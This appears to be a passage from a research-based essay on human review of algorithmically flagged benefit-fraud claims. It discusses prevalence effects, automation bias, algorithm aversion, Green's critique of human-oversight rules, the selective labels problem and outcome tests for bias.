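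In the study closest to casework, Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to act as members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals. A third of the proposals were unethical at first, but for half of the students that share fell to about 4%. Those students then rejected more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at the start. In another version, which used dots, blue dots became more common rather than rarer, and people's idea of blue narrowed.

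If these results hold for flagging, a reviewer who moves from ordinary claims to a queue full of fraud will come to see borderline files as fairly innocent. Staff who handle the unflagged claims might start to treat small inconsistencies as suspicious, because they rarely see anything worse. Changing the threshold could have a similar effect. In the earlier example, a looser setting lowered the hit rate from 29% to 17%, so a reviewer used to the stricter setting might begin to refuse claims that would previously have seemed acceptable.

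### How feedback changes the direction

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found a good explanation for the conflict. They repeated the dot task, with usable data from 51 people, and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. When people were told after each answer whether it was right, they said "blue" less often as blue dots became rare, as in the search experiments. Without that feedback, they said it more often.

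The suggested reason is that people keep track of different things depending on whether they get feedback. Those who get it notice a growing share of false alarms and become more cautious, while those who don't notice only a long run of "no" answers and may start to wonder whether the standard is too strict. The effect of feedback can last after it stops, since people who did the feedback version first kept some of their caution in the next one.

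Most reviewers of flagged cases probably get little feedback, and it is lopsided. If a refused claimant appeals and wins, the office can learn that the refusal was wrong, provided someone passes the result back. A fraudster whose claim was approved has good reason to keep quiet. The widening and narrowing that Levari found may therefore be the better guide for an office where nobody hears about appeals, and the search results for one where reviewers get regular quality checks. Mammogram reading does not fit this neatly, because radiologists in a clinic seldom learn at once whether they were right, yet they still missed more of the cancers when cancer was rare. Their long experience of how rare cancer is may take the place of feedback.

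The mix of cases on which reviewers get feedback can affect how many rare cases they miss, even when the caseload stays the same. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) report a field experiment with people who label images of white blood cells on DiagnosUs, a commercial medical crowdsourcing platform. In every condition, 20% of the images awaiting a label showed cancerous cells. Among the images that came with feedback, the experimenters set the share showing cancerous cells at either 20% or 50%. People in the 50% condition missed fewer cancerous cells.

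A benefits office makes a similar choice when it picks examples for training and quality checks. If most of the examples are proven frauds, reviewers may come to expect fraud more often than it occurs in their queue. That would help them catch fraud among unflagged claims, where they are likely to miss it, but it could increase wrongful refusals among flagged claims.

### The ordinary cases a reviewer never sees

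Pre-selection also makes it harder to learn what fraud looks like. Suppose 30% of fraudulent claimants opened their bank account in the past three months. A reviewer who confirms 600 frauds will see about 180 new accounts and may reasonably treat a new account as a warning sign. But if 30% of honest claimants also have new accounts, perhaps because many people open one when they first claim, a new account is no evidence of fraud, whereas it is strong evidence if only 3% of them do. The reviewer cannot tell which is true without knowing how common new accounts are among honest claimants outside the queue.

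The 2,970 honest people inside the queue are a poor substitute for those outside it. If the model gives weight to new accounts, new accounts will be common in this group even if they are rare elsewhere. The reviewer also may not be sure these people are honest, since an approval often means only that the check found nothing.

People are not very good at such comparisons even with all the information. *Self‐truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment and related decision* reviews earlier work which found that they tend to give too much weight to cases where two things occur together and too little to the other combinations. The 180 frauds with new accounts will be easier to remember than ordinary claims with the same feature. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, an article on AI in US anti-fraud work, warns that examiners are drawn to familiar patterns of fraud. A pre-selected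 queue would tend to strengthen that habit by supplying more of the patterns the model already looks for.

People can, it seems, learn to recognise what is normal. In the four experiments reported in *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, novices studied 14 kinds of harmless item that passengers may carry, then searched simulated bags effectively for threats. Such training is promising because it can improve sensitivity, whereas a change in prevalence mostly moves the criterion and exchanges one kind of error for the other.

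An office can restore some of the reviewer's ability to compare flagged claims with ordinary ones by mixing ordinary claims into the queue, as DWP does with its control cases. Adding 3,570 randomly chosen claims to the 3,570 flagged ones would reduce the share of fraudulent claims in the queue from 17% to about 9%. Reviewers would see more normal files and have less reason to presume guilt. But the office would have twice as many claims to review and would delay payment to several thousand more people, nearly all of them honest.

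### Less time for each case

The number of flags determines how long a reviewer can spend on each one. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of case reviews in the US food-stamp programme, assumes that staff need five minutes per flag, whether or not the flag is correct. At that rate, one full-time reviewer would need about eight weeks for the 3,570 flagged claims and more than four years for all 100,000. The time saved is a good reason to use a flagging system.

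Five minutes may be enough to correct a mistyped income figure, but it is very little time to decide whether someone has lied. In the simulation, the AI points to a particular problem, and a successful review fixes only that problem. A real reviewer who works this way might never notice that the same claimant is being underpaid for another reason.

Reviewers can also end up with less time per claim without anyone deciding to reduce it. In the earlier example, they received 1,390 claims under the stricter threshold. If the office moves to the looser threshold and hires nobody, the same staff hours must cover 3,570 claims, and the time per claim falls from five minutes to less than two.

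*Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of people who check AI-generated drafts, suggests that busy periods can make this worse. Time spent checking one draft delays the others, so a reviewer does best to check only those above a certain risk. This cut-off rises as the queue grows. If the drafts are also riskier than usual, as they may be at peak times, reviewers check more selectively when careful checking would be most useful.

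This result can arise without psychological bias, because the reviewer in the model uses scarce time sensibly. A benefits office could face the same problem after a large employer closes and many people with complicated circumstances apply at once. How a hurried reviewer handles a doubtful claim will depend on the office's rules. If a refusal requires written reasons and an approval takes one click, time pressure should favour approval, but if staff can refuse a claim for missing documents without asking for them, it may well favour refusal.

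### Cases marked low-risk

In some systems, staff still decide the cases that the model doesn't flag, but they know these are the low-risk ones. The withdrawn Home Office visa tool worked roughly like this. In the example, only 400 of the 96,430 unflagged claims are fraudulent. If staff read all of them with the same skill as before (a *d′* of 2) and set their criterion to suit that share of fraud, then by the formula they would catch about 16 of the 400 and wrongly refuse about 9 honest people. Reading every file to catch so few would be hard to justify, and staff would probably skim.

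People seem especially likely to miss very rare targets. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) analysed data from a game in which players search luggage for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Individual types of fraud could easily be that rare among unflagged claims, even if fraud as a whole is not.

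Reviewers may miss rare cases partly because their attention wanders. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. If that also holds for casework, giving staff more time with each unflagged file would help little, and mixing the work or shortening the sessions might help more.

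A second opinion does not reliably fix this either. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students classified cell images, only 10% of which showed cancerous cells. The average student missed 51% of the cancerous images, and a majority vote among seven students missed even more. Voting helps when each person is more likely to be right than wrong, but these students shared a bias towards "no", which voting reinforced. Two officials who have both spent months on low-risk claims might likewise agree too easily that nothing is wrong, and miss an underpayment as readily as a fraud.

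### From laboratory tasks to case files

The evidence is more convincing for staff who handle unflagged claims than for those who review flagged ones. In most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues collected, targets appeared in 2–5% of displays. Relatively few conditions had targets in more than 10% of displays, where the researchers would expect only a subtle bias. A queue with 17% fraud falls in this less-studied range. Fraud is still rare in that queue by laboratory standards, so its reviewers may be more inclined to approve claims than people who see equal numbers of honest and fraudulent ones.

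Reading a case file also differs from looking for a knife in an X-ray. The dots in Levari's experiments appeared for half a second, while a reviewer can reread a bank statement, phone the claimant or ask a colleague. Some laboratory misses may come from the habit of pressing the same key repeatedly, which matters less when a reviewer has to write down reasons. Studies that give feedback after every answer may also show a larger effect than occurs in workplaces where people rarely learn whether they were right.

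The ethics-board experiment is closer to a reviewer's work because it used text and had no time limit, but the proposals averaged 25 words and the students' decisions had no consequences. The question they were judging also had no objectively correct answer, so a similar effect is most plausible where a legal test is vague, such as whether a marriage is genuine or whether a claimant had a good reason for reporting a change late. A reviewer's standard has much less room to drift under a rule that bars claims from anyone with savings above a fixed amount.

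No published field experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied the share of problem cases in the queues of benefit caseworkers, fraud investigators or content moderators. The nearest is probably the DiagnosUs experiment, whose participants were labelling cells. The direction of any effect on flagged claimants is therefore uncertain, and an agency would have to test its own reviewers to learn how they respond.

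## How far reviewers follow the flag

A reviewer who knows that a system flagged a case may treat the flag as evidence. This can do a lot of damage, because most of the flags may be wrong. In the earlier example, 2,970 of the 3,570 flagged claims were honest, and a reviewer who always trusted the system would refuse them all. Reviewers seldom defer nearly that much, but wrong advice does change some of their decisions, and they also reject a surprising amount of correct advice.

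### Two kinds of error

Much of the early research concerned aircraft cockpits. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, with or without an automated aid that was usually but not always right. Students with the aid did worse at monitoring the instruments. They made two kinds of error, together known as automation bias: errors of omission, missing problems that the aid had not pointed out, and errors of commission, doing what the aid recommended although reliable instruments contradicted it. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that neither training nor instructions to check the system prevented it.

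In casework, a reviewer who refuses an honest claimant because of the flag commits an error of commission. Errors of omission are most likely among unflagged claims, but they can also happen in a flagged file if the reviewer checks only the problem the system marked.

The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject correct advice, often after seeing the system make a mistake. A reviewer with this tendency would clear more honest claimants but also approve more fraudulent claims.

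Researchers measure automation bias in different ways. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, used the rate at which participants agreed with the AI's recommendations. That rate is hard to interpret alone, since a good reviewer should agree with correct recommendations. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where someone first reaches the right answer alone and then abandons it for the system's wrong one.

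*Stuck on Suggestions* also cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software made an incorrect judgement 26% more likely. Suppose reviewers who saw no flags would wrongly refuse 10% of the 2,970 honest claimants in the queue. A relative increase of 26% would raise that to 12.6%, so about 77 more people would be wrongly refused. This is only a rough guide to the scale, because the 26% figure comes from medicine and not from benefits casework.

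### Child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania

The best evidence from real casework comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate each report of possible abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a model has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a period when the highest-risk reports carried the label "mandatory screen-in", but a worker could still decline to investigate them with a supervisor's approval.

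For some time the system miscalculated part of the model's input, for instance by returning zeros for a family's past contact with public services, so the workers saw some scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and checked whether the workers had followed the wrong ones. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

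The workers used the tool. The overall share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45%, but it rose from 58% to 71% among reports whose correct score fell in the mandatory range. They also noticed many of the scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Among the reports they investigated, more than half of the underscored ones led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers had good reasons for looking further.

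The results are less reassuring for families whose scores were too high. Workers investigated 66% of all reports the screen labelled mandatory, and 57% of those that should not have had the label. They resisted the mistaken label somewhat more, but still investigated most of these families. They may have thought it worse to leave a child in danger than to investigate needlessly, or they may not have wanted to ask a supervisor for approval, but the data cannot separate these explanations.

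The fault was also easier to catch than many errors would be, because workers could find the history the model had missed in the county's records. If a model gives an honest claimant a high score because the claim resembles past frauds, every input may be accurate and the records will show no discrepancy. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured how workers handled scores calculated from wrong inputs, not how they would handle a correctly calculated score that was wrong about the family.

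Conditions in the county were also favourable, because the workers had made these decisions for years without a score and had time to look at the underlying data. De-Arteaga and colleagues were unsure whether staff hired after the tool arrived would do as well. An agency that has used flags for a decade may have few reviewers left who have worked without them.

### Recruiters and lenders

Reviewers who often disagree with a system can still let its bias into the results. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added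 up numbers against the clock or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

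The professionals followed the two models equally, and neither very closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by following the advice every time. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

Yet the generic model still changed whom they chose. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared when they used the fair model, and they favoured men when they used the generic one. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants. An agency that looked only at how often its reviewers disagreed with a system might conclude that they were independent, even while the system was biasing their decisions against one group.

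The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well. It is less clear that AI advice increased the influence of the professionals' own prejudices, because their stated preferences affected their choices about equally whether they had advice from either model or no AI advice.

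In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted better guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they did not find out whether their decisions had been right. Benefit reviewers could easily be in the same position, especially if their managers care mainly about how much fraud they find.

An experiment in *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) also found that people rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Only 9.0% of members of the public and 3.9% of a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point followed incorrect advice, while about 45% of each group rejected correct advice. The experiment did not test errors of omission, in which people miss problems that the system has not mentioned.

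### Advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers may also follow a system selectively, when its advice matches what they already believe. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested this in the Netherlands with predictions of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about those teachers. In their first two studies, with 605 and 904 members of the public, participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. But in the second study, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This selective adherence was about equally strong for human and algorithmic advice.

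A third study, of 1,345 civil servants, again found no general automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory risk model. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but officials might also differ from the public for more lasting reasons, and the results are consistent with either explanation.

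Police officers are selective in a related way. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, showed Dutch officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. This could help them reject a bad recommendation, but it also means a fair system would do little to correct an officer with biased intuition.

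Selective adherence is especially worrying in a flagging system because it can multiply a bias in which cases are flagged. Suppose a model flags 3% of honest claimants in one group and 6% in another, and reviewers wrongly refuse 10% of those flagged in the first group and 15% in the second because they find the second group's flags more believable. Out of every 1,000 honest claimants in each group, reviewers would refuse three in the first and nine in the second. That is a threefold difference, but an audit of the model alone would find only the twofold difference in flags.

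### When the advice is missing

People can also draw conclusions from the absence of advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when a system withholds advice that is likely to do harm and leaves the decision to the user. In the study, 259 US clinicians read descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once, and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease.

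Each clinician handled three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, half the clinicians saw all of the model's predictions. For the other half, the system replaced potentially harmful predictions with a message that the model "defers to you". The table compares decisions on the conditions where the system had identified a prediction as potentially harmful.

| What the clinician saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
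|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The harmful predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Clinicians who saw the predictions gave more unneeded treatments and missed more needed ones. Withholding the predictions eliminated almost all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Clinicians in the group with withheld predictions had to confirm, before continuing, that they understood the message implied nothing about whether the patient had the condition. Some may still have taken it as a sign that the patient did not have it. Or the conditions the model did predict may have come to mind more easily.

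The experiment probably overstates the benefit of withholding advice. Jabbour and colleagues chose which predictions to hide by comparing them with the known diagnoses, so about 89% of the hidden predictions were wrong. A real system has to rely on its own estimate of uncertainty, so it would hide more good advice and show more bad advice than the experiment did.

Similarly, if a system flags only a claimant's income, a benefits reviewer may check the housing costs less carefully than if there had been no system. Experience with such tools could reduce this problem. When the model deferred, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by 2 points among those who had. But Jabbour and colleagues did not test that difference for statistical significance, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

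### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because their participants differed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies in which experts did a task from their own job found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. This fits the Pennsylvania results. But Jabbour's clinicians were also doing familiar work, and the wrong advice still reduced their accuracy by 12 points.

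The kind of judgement may also matter, but researchers disagree about how. De-Arteaga and colleagues associate automation bias with diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, and algorithm aversion with predictions about what people will do. The *Survey* found most of its examples of automation bias in predictive tasks and suggests that the difficulty of these tasks increases the bias. A fraud check is mostly diagnostic even though the flag comes from a prediction, because the claimant either hid the income or didn't.

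#### Accuracy and time

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes in its review of the research that people tend to rely more on systems they believe are accurate, and that false alarms often lead them to ignore a system. A reviewer who knows that most flags in a queue are false alarms should give each one fairly little weight, but one who isn't told the hit rate may assume that the system is usually right.

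Reviewers may rely on flags more when they are short of time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) lists a 2026 face-matching experiment in which time pressure reportedly increased reliance on automation. But *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the wider evidence as ambiguous and suggests that the effect may depend on the task. The research therefore doesn't establish whether a limit of, say, five minutes per file is safe.

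#### Accountability and effort

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that affect how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier work in which making people answer for their decisions reduced the bias. The effect probably depends on which decisions they have to answer for. If managers question reviewers about every fraudulent claim they approved but never about an honest claimant who gave up after a refusal, following the flag is safer for the reviewers' careers.

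Reviewers are also more likely to accept an AI's output when disagreeing takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop: How Humans Evaluate AI-Generated Suggestions* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants only had to mark wrong figures, while others also had to correct them. Those who had to make corrections were less engaged and accepted more of the wrong suggestions. Many offices also make disagreement more work by requiring a written justification or a supervisor's approval only from staff who depart from the system.

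#### Suspicion or recommendation

Most of these experiments tested advice about what to decide, whereas a flag often only marks a case as needing attention. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two. In the study, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line about men in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or, if they thought the man might turn violent, call the police.

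Some participants received a recommendation, such as to call the police. Others saw only that the model had "flagged this call for risk of violence". For some groups of participants, the researchers had deliberately trained the model to suggest calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men. Participants without AI showed no significant racial or religious bias.

Clinicians' odds of calling the police were 2.8 times as high when the biased model recommended it. When the model only flagged a risk, the odds ratio was 0.87, which was not significantly different from no effect. Among non-experts, the odds ratios were 3.8 for recommendations and 0.99 for flags. This is strong evidence that a system's wording affects whether people follow it.

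The evidence that milder wording also prevents discrimination is weaker. Among clinicians who saw the biased recommendations, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for a Black man as for a white man, compared with 1.12 times among those who saw the flags, but the uncertainty ranges for these figures overlap considerably. A drawback of the milder wording was that participants made less use of the unbiased model's advice.

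A benefits agency could probably reduce reviewers' over-reliance on flags by wording them as "check the reported income" instead of "likely fraud". But the wording will not help much if the file arrives in the fraud team's inbox, because reviewers will already know what the agency suspects.

### Green's case against human oversight rules

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that laws relying on human reviewers may do more harm than good if those reviewers are unreliable. The paper surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals. Some restrict decisions made solely by algorithms, some require that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches has good empirical support.

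An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions with a token signature. Discretion also helps little if officials use it badly. Judges in several US jurisdictions have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. Green thinks the usual requirements for meaningful oversight, such as the authority to disagree with the system, either fail to improve decisions or are very hard to achieve.

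Green also argues that a rule requiring human oversight reassures legislators and the public even if the oversight doesn't work, so an agency can adopt a tool that would otherwise be too flawed to defend. When something goes wrong, frontline staff take the blame, though they had the least say in the tool's design. Green would instead make agencies justify the use of an algorithm in writing and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. An agency could use the tool only after the public had reviewed this justification and a democratic process had approved it.

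This criticism applies especially to systems that only flag cases. Green mainly discussed officials who evaluate an algorithm's output, but a reviewer of flagged claims often has no say over the flag, and can't undo a delay that has already happened or notice that the model selects one group too often.

The evidence against reviewers may be weaker than Green suggests. Several of the studies that found automation bias used people with no relevant expertise, and Green acknowledges that the Pennsylvania screeners are a partial exception. De-Arteaga and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion to Green's from those screeners, that agencies should keep humans involved and design systems that help them spot mistakes.

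A better reply, I think, would be to ask what would happen without the reviewer.

In the earlier example, a reviewer who wrongly refuses one in ten of the honest claimants still approves 2,673 people whom a fully automated system would have refused. Green, who also opposes full automation, could answer that the agency might never have introduced the tool without the reassurance of a reviewer, in which case none of the 2,970 honest claimants would have been flagged. The comparison with full automation is a good reason to keep reviewers once a system is running, but the possibility that there would otherwise be no system is a good reason not to accept their presence as an argument for introducing one.

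Oversight can have purposes besides catching errors. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) relates it to several kinds of fairness under the EU's AI Act, including accountability, empathy and non-discrimination. A reviewer who hears that a claimant missed a deadline because of a stay in hospital can respond to that, and someone is then answerable for the decision. A reviewer can provide these benefits without being more accurate than the model, but only with some contact with the claimant, which a reviewer who spends five minutes on the papers may never have.

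Green's alternative could also fail, because an agency could write an 80-page justification that is as empty as a single sentence about human oversight. Even so, Green seems right that the agency should have to prove its reviewers can do what it says they do. This is compatible with Ugale's recommendation that pilots and audits in anti-fraud work examine how staff actually use a tool as well as how accurate the model is. The claim that human oversight generally fails is harder to defend, because the results depend so much on the task and the working conditions.

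### What reduces over-reliance

Asking people to judge a case before they see the system's advice is one of the better-supported remedies. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested it with 199 people, along with two other ways to make them stop and think, which were delaying the advice and showing it only when they pressed a button. These designs, which the researchers call cognitive forcing, reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited more.

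The method also takes time. One extra minute per file would add about 60 hours for the 3,570 flagged claims. It is hard to apply fully to a flag, because a reviewer who works only on flagged cases knows about the flag before opening the file. An agency that doesn't hide the flag itself could still hide the reason for it until the reviewer has recorded a first opinion.

Explanations have a mixed record. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong, and Selten and colleagues found no effect on police officers' trust. Research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the system's answer is easy compared with working it out alone. A reviewer can quickly check a note that the employer reported £1,400 and the claimant £900, but a note that the claim resembles earlier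 frauds gives the reviewer nothing to check and may only add to the suspicion.

Paying people for accuracy does not seem to help much. Bonuses had no consistent effect in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, and the professionals in Gaudeul's study ignored profitable advice even though their pay depended on the result. Attitudes mattered more in Beck's experiment, where people who were sceptical of AI found more of its errors and were more accurate overall than those who favoured automation. This is a correlation, so making staff more sceptical would not necessarily improve an agency's decisions.

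The 2010 review suggests that general training is a weak remedy, which is a reason for caution about the Austrian court's reliance on guidelines and controls for employment advisers. More specific information might work better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. The hit rate is probably the most useful fact to give reviewers of a flagged queue, because a reviewer who overestimates it is likely to refuse more honest people. That prediction comes from the earlier formula, not from a trial with caseworkers, but telling reviewers the hit rate would be easy to test.

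Requiring reasons could also help, as long as it doesn't make disagreeing with the flag harder than following it. An agency could ask reviewers to support every refusal with evidence from the file, without mentioning the flag or the score. At five minutes each, written reasons for the 897 refusals in the example would take about 75 hours. Reviewers could still decide first and find a justification afterwards, so the agency would need to check some of the reasons against the files.

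## What the records of reviewed cases cannot show

An agency checking a flagging system will usually start with its own records of how many cases the system flagged and what the reviewers decided. These records are useful for finding false alarms. But they cover only the cases the system selected, so they do not show how many problem cases it missed, and they can make an unfair system look fair.

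### Cases without an outcome

In 2017 Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues called this the selective labels problem. A label is the known outcome of a case, such as fraud or no fraud, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which cases get one. In bail, one of their main examples, a judge has to release a defendant for the court to learn whether that person returns for trial, so nobody knows whether the jailed defendants would have returned.

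In the earlier example of 100,000 claims, an official could work out the hit rate from the 3,570 reviewed cases, but not the share of all fraud that the system caught. The system caught 60% of frauds and missed 400, but the reviewed cases could have looked the same if it had caught 6% and missed 9,400.

Researchers often estimate outcomes for unexamined cases from examined cases that resemble them. This is risky with bail, because a judge may react to something the file does not record, such as how the defendant behaved in court. A model uses only recorded data, so a statistician can know exactly why it selected each case. But if every examined case scored above the model's threshold, there are no outcomes for cases below it, and any estimate for them is a guess that the pattern above the threshold continues below it.

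Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. If a court assigns cases more or less at random, the most lenient judge releases the most defendants, so more outcomes are known for that judge's cases. Researchers can take the defendants that judge released, use a model to remove the riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, and compare how often the remaining defendants failed to appear with how often the stricter judge's released defendants did.

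A benefits department could do something similar if two offices handled comparable claims at different thresholds. If one office examined 10% of its claims, its records would show fairly well what a 3% rule would have found, but not what a 20% rule would have. A department that uses the same model and threshold everywhere has no such variation.

### Verdicts counted as facts

For the cases that reviewers do examine, the record contains their verdict, which may be wrong. If the reviewers in the earlier example correctly refuse all 600 frauds but also refuse one in ten of the honest claimants, the office records 897 frauds and a hit rate of 25%, when the true hit rate is 17%. If they wrongly refuse one in five, the recorded hit rate rises to 33%. Careless reviewing can therefore make a model's hit rate look twice as high as it is, and refusing people because of the flag has the same effect.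 Reviewers also miss real fraud, which lowers the recorded hit rate.

Sometimes the verdict records only that a person did not reply. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) conducts most of its audits by post, and if a taxpayer doesn't answer in time, the agency generally disallows whatever it was questioning. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, point out that failing to reply does not necessarily mean the person was ineligible, and that it is more common among Black taxpayers. A model trained on these verdicts could partly learn to identify people who struggle with official letters.

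### Equal hit rates and unequal treatment

The outcome test, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker, is a way to detect bias from the records of examined cases alone. It compares hit rates between groups. If police search Black drivers on weaker evidence than white drivers, their searches of Black drivers should find drugs less often. On this reasoning, a lower hit rate for one group suggests bias against it, and equal hit rates suggest no bias.

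In 2001, John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd applied the test to car searches on a Maryland highway. Police searched Black drivers far more often than their share of the traffic would predict, but found drugs in about a third of searches of both Black and white drivers. Knowles and colleagues concluded that the police were trying to find as many drugs as possible and were not prejudiced against Black drivers.

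Equal hit rates are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 people, including 200 who commit fraud. The system flags 500 people in A, including 100 who commit fraud, and 750 in B, including 150 who do. Reviewers judge every case correctly, so the hit rate is 20% in both groups.

The table shows these two groups, along with a version of B that has 300 frauds.

| | A, with 200 frauds | B, with 200 frauds | B, with 300 frauds |
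|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 500 | 750 | 750 |
| Frauds found | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Hit rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Frauds missed | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Share of frauds caught | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Share of honest people flagged | 4.1% | 6.1% | 6.2% |

The agency sees only the first three rows, which are identical for both versions of B. Someone reading its records would conclude that B commits 50% more fraud than A. In the first version that is false, because the difference comes entirely from closer scrutiny of B. An honest person in B is also about 50% more likely to be checked than an honest person in A, which the hit rates do not show.

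If B really had 300 frauds, a higher burden on its honest members would be harder to avoid. A system that catches the same share of fraud in each group with the same hit rate must flag more of the honest people in the group with the higher base rate. The agency would then have to choose between several reasonable ideas of fairness. If each group had 200 frauds, it would not have to choose, because it could give both groups the same hit rate, chance of detection and burden. The agency can't tell from its records which of these situations it is in.

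The outcome test has another flaw, called infra-marginality. Unequal standards affect borderline cases, but a hit rate averages over everyone flagged, including people far above the borderline. Suppose a department examines tenants whose risk of fraud is at least 10%, but homeowners only if their risk is at least 20%. It examines 300 tenants with a 10% risk and 100 with a 50% risk, and finds 80 cases of fraud. It also examines 400 homeowners, all with a 20% risk, and finds 80 cases. Both hit rates are 20%, even though the department is stricter with tenants.

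The outcome test can also suggest bias when a rule is fair. If the department lowers the homeowners' threshold to 10%, it begins to treat both groups alike. But it also examines another 400 homeowners with a 10% risk, so the overall hit rate for homeowners falls to 15%, and the test would now suggest bias against them.

Camelia Simoiu, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel proposed a better test in 2017. It uses search rates as well as hit rates to estimate the level of suspicion at which police search each group. In data on 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, they found that police searched Black and Hispanic drivers on less evidence than white drivers. The method requires records of drivers whom police stopped but did not search, and assumptions about how risk varies within each group. An agency that keeps the scores of unflagged cases has some of the necessary data, but it doesn't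 know how many of those cases were fraudulent.

### Bias in who gets examined

If the flagging was biased, comparing reviewers' decisions can also mislead an agency about whether its reviewers are fair. This can happen even though records of flagged cases contain every decision the reviewers made, which makes them seem better suited to judging the reviewers than the model.

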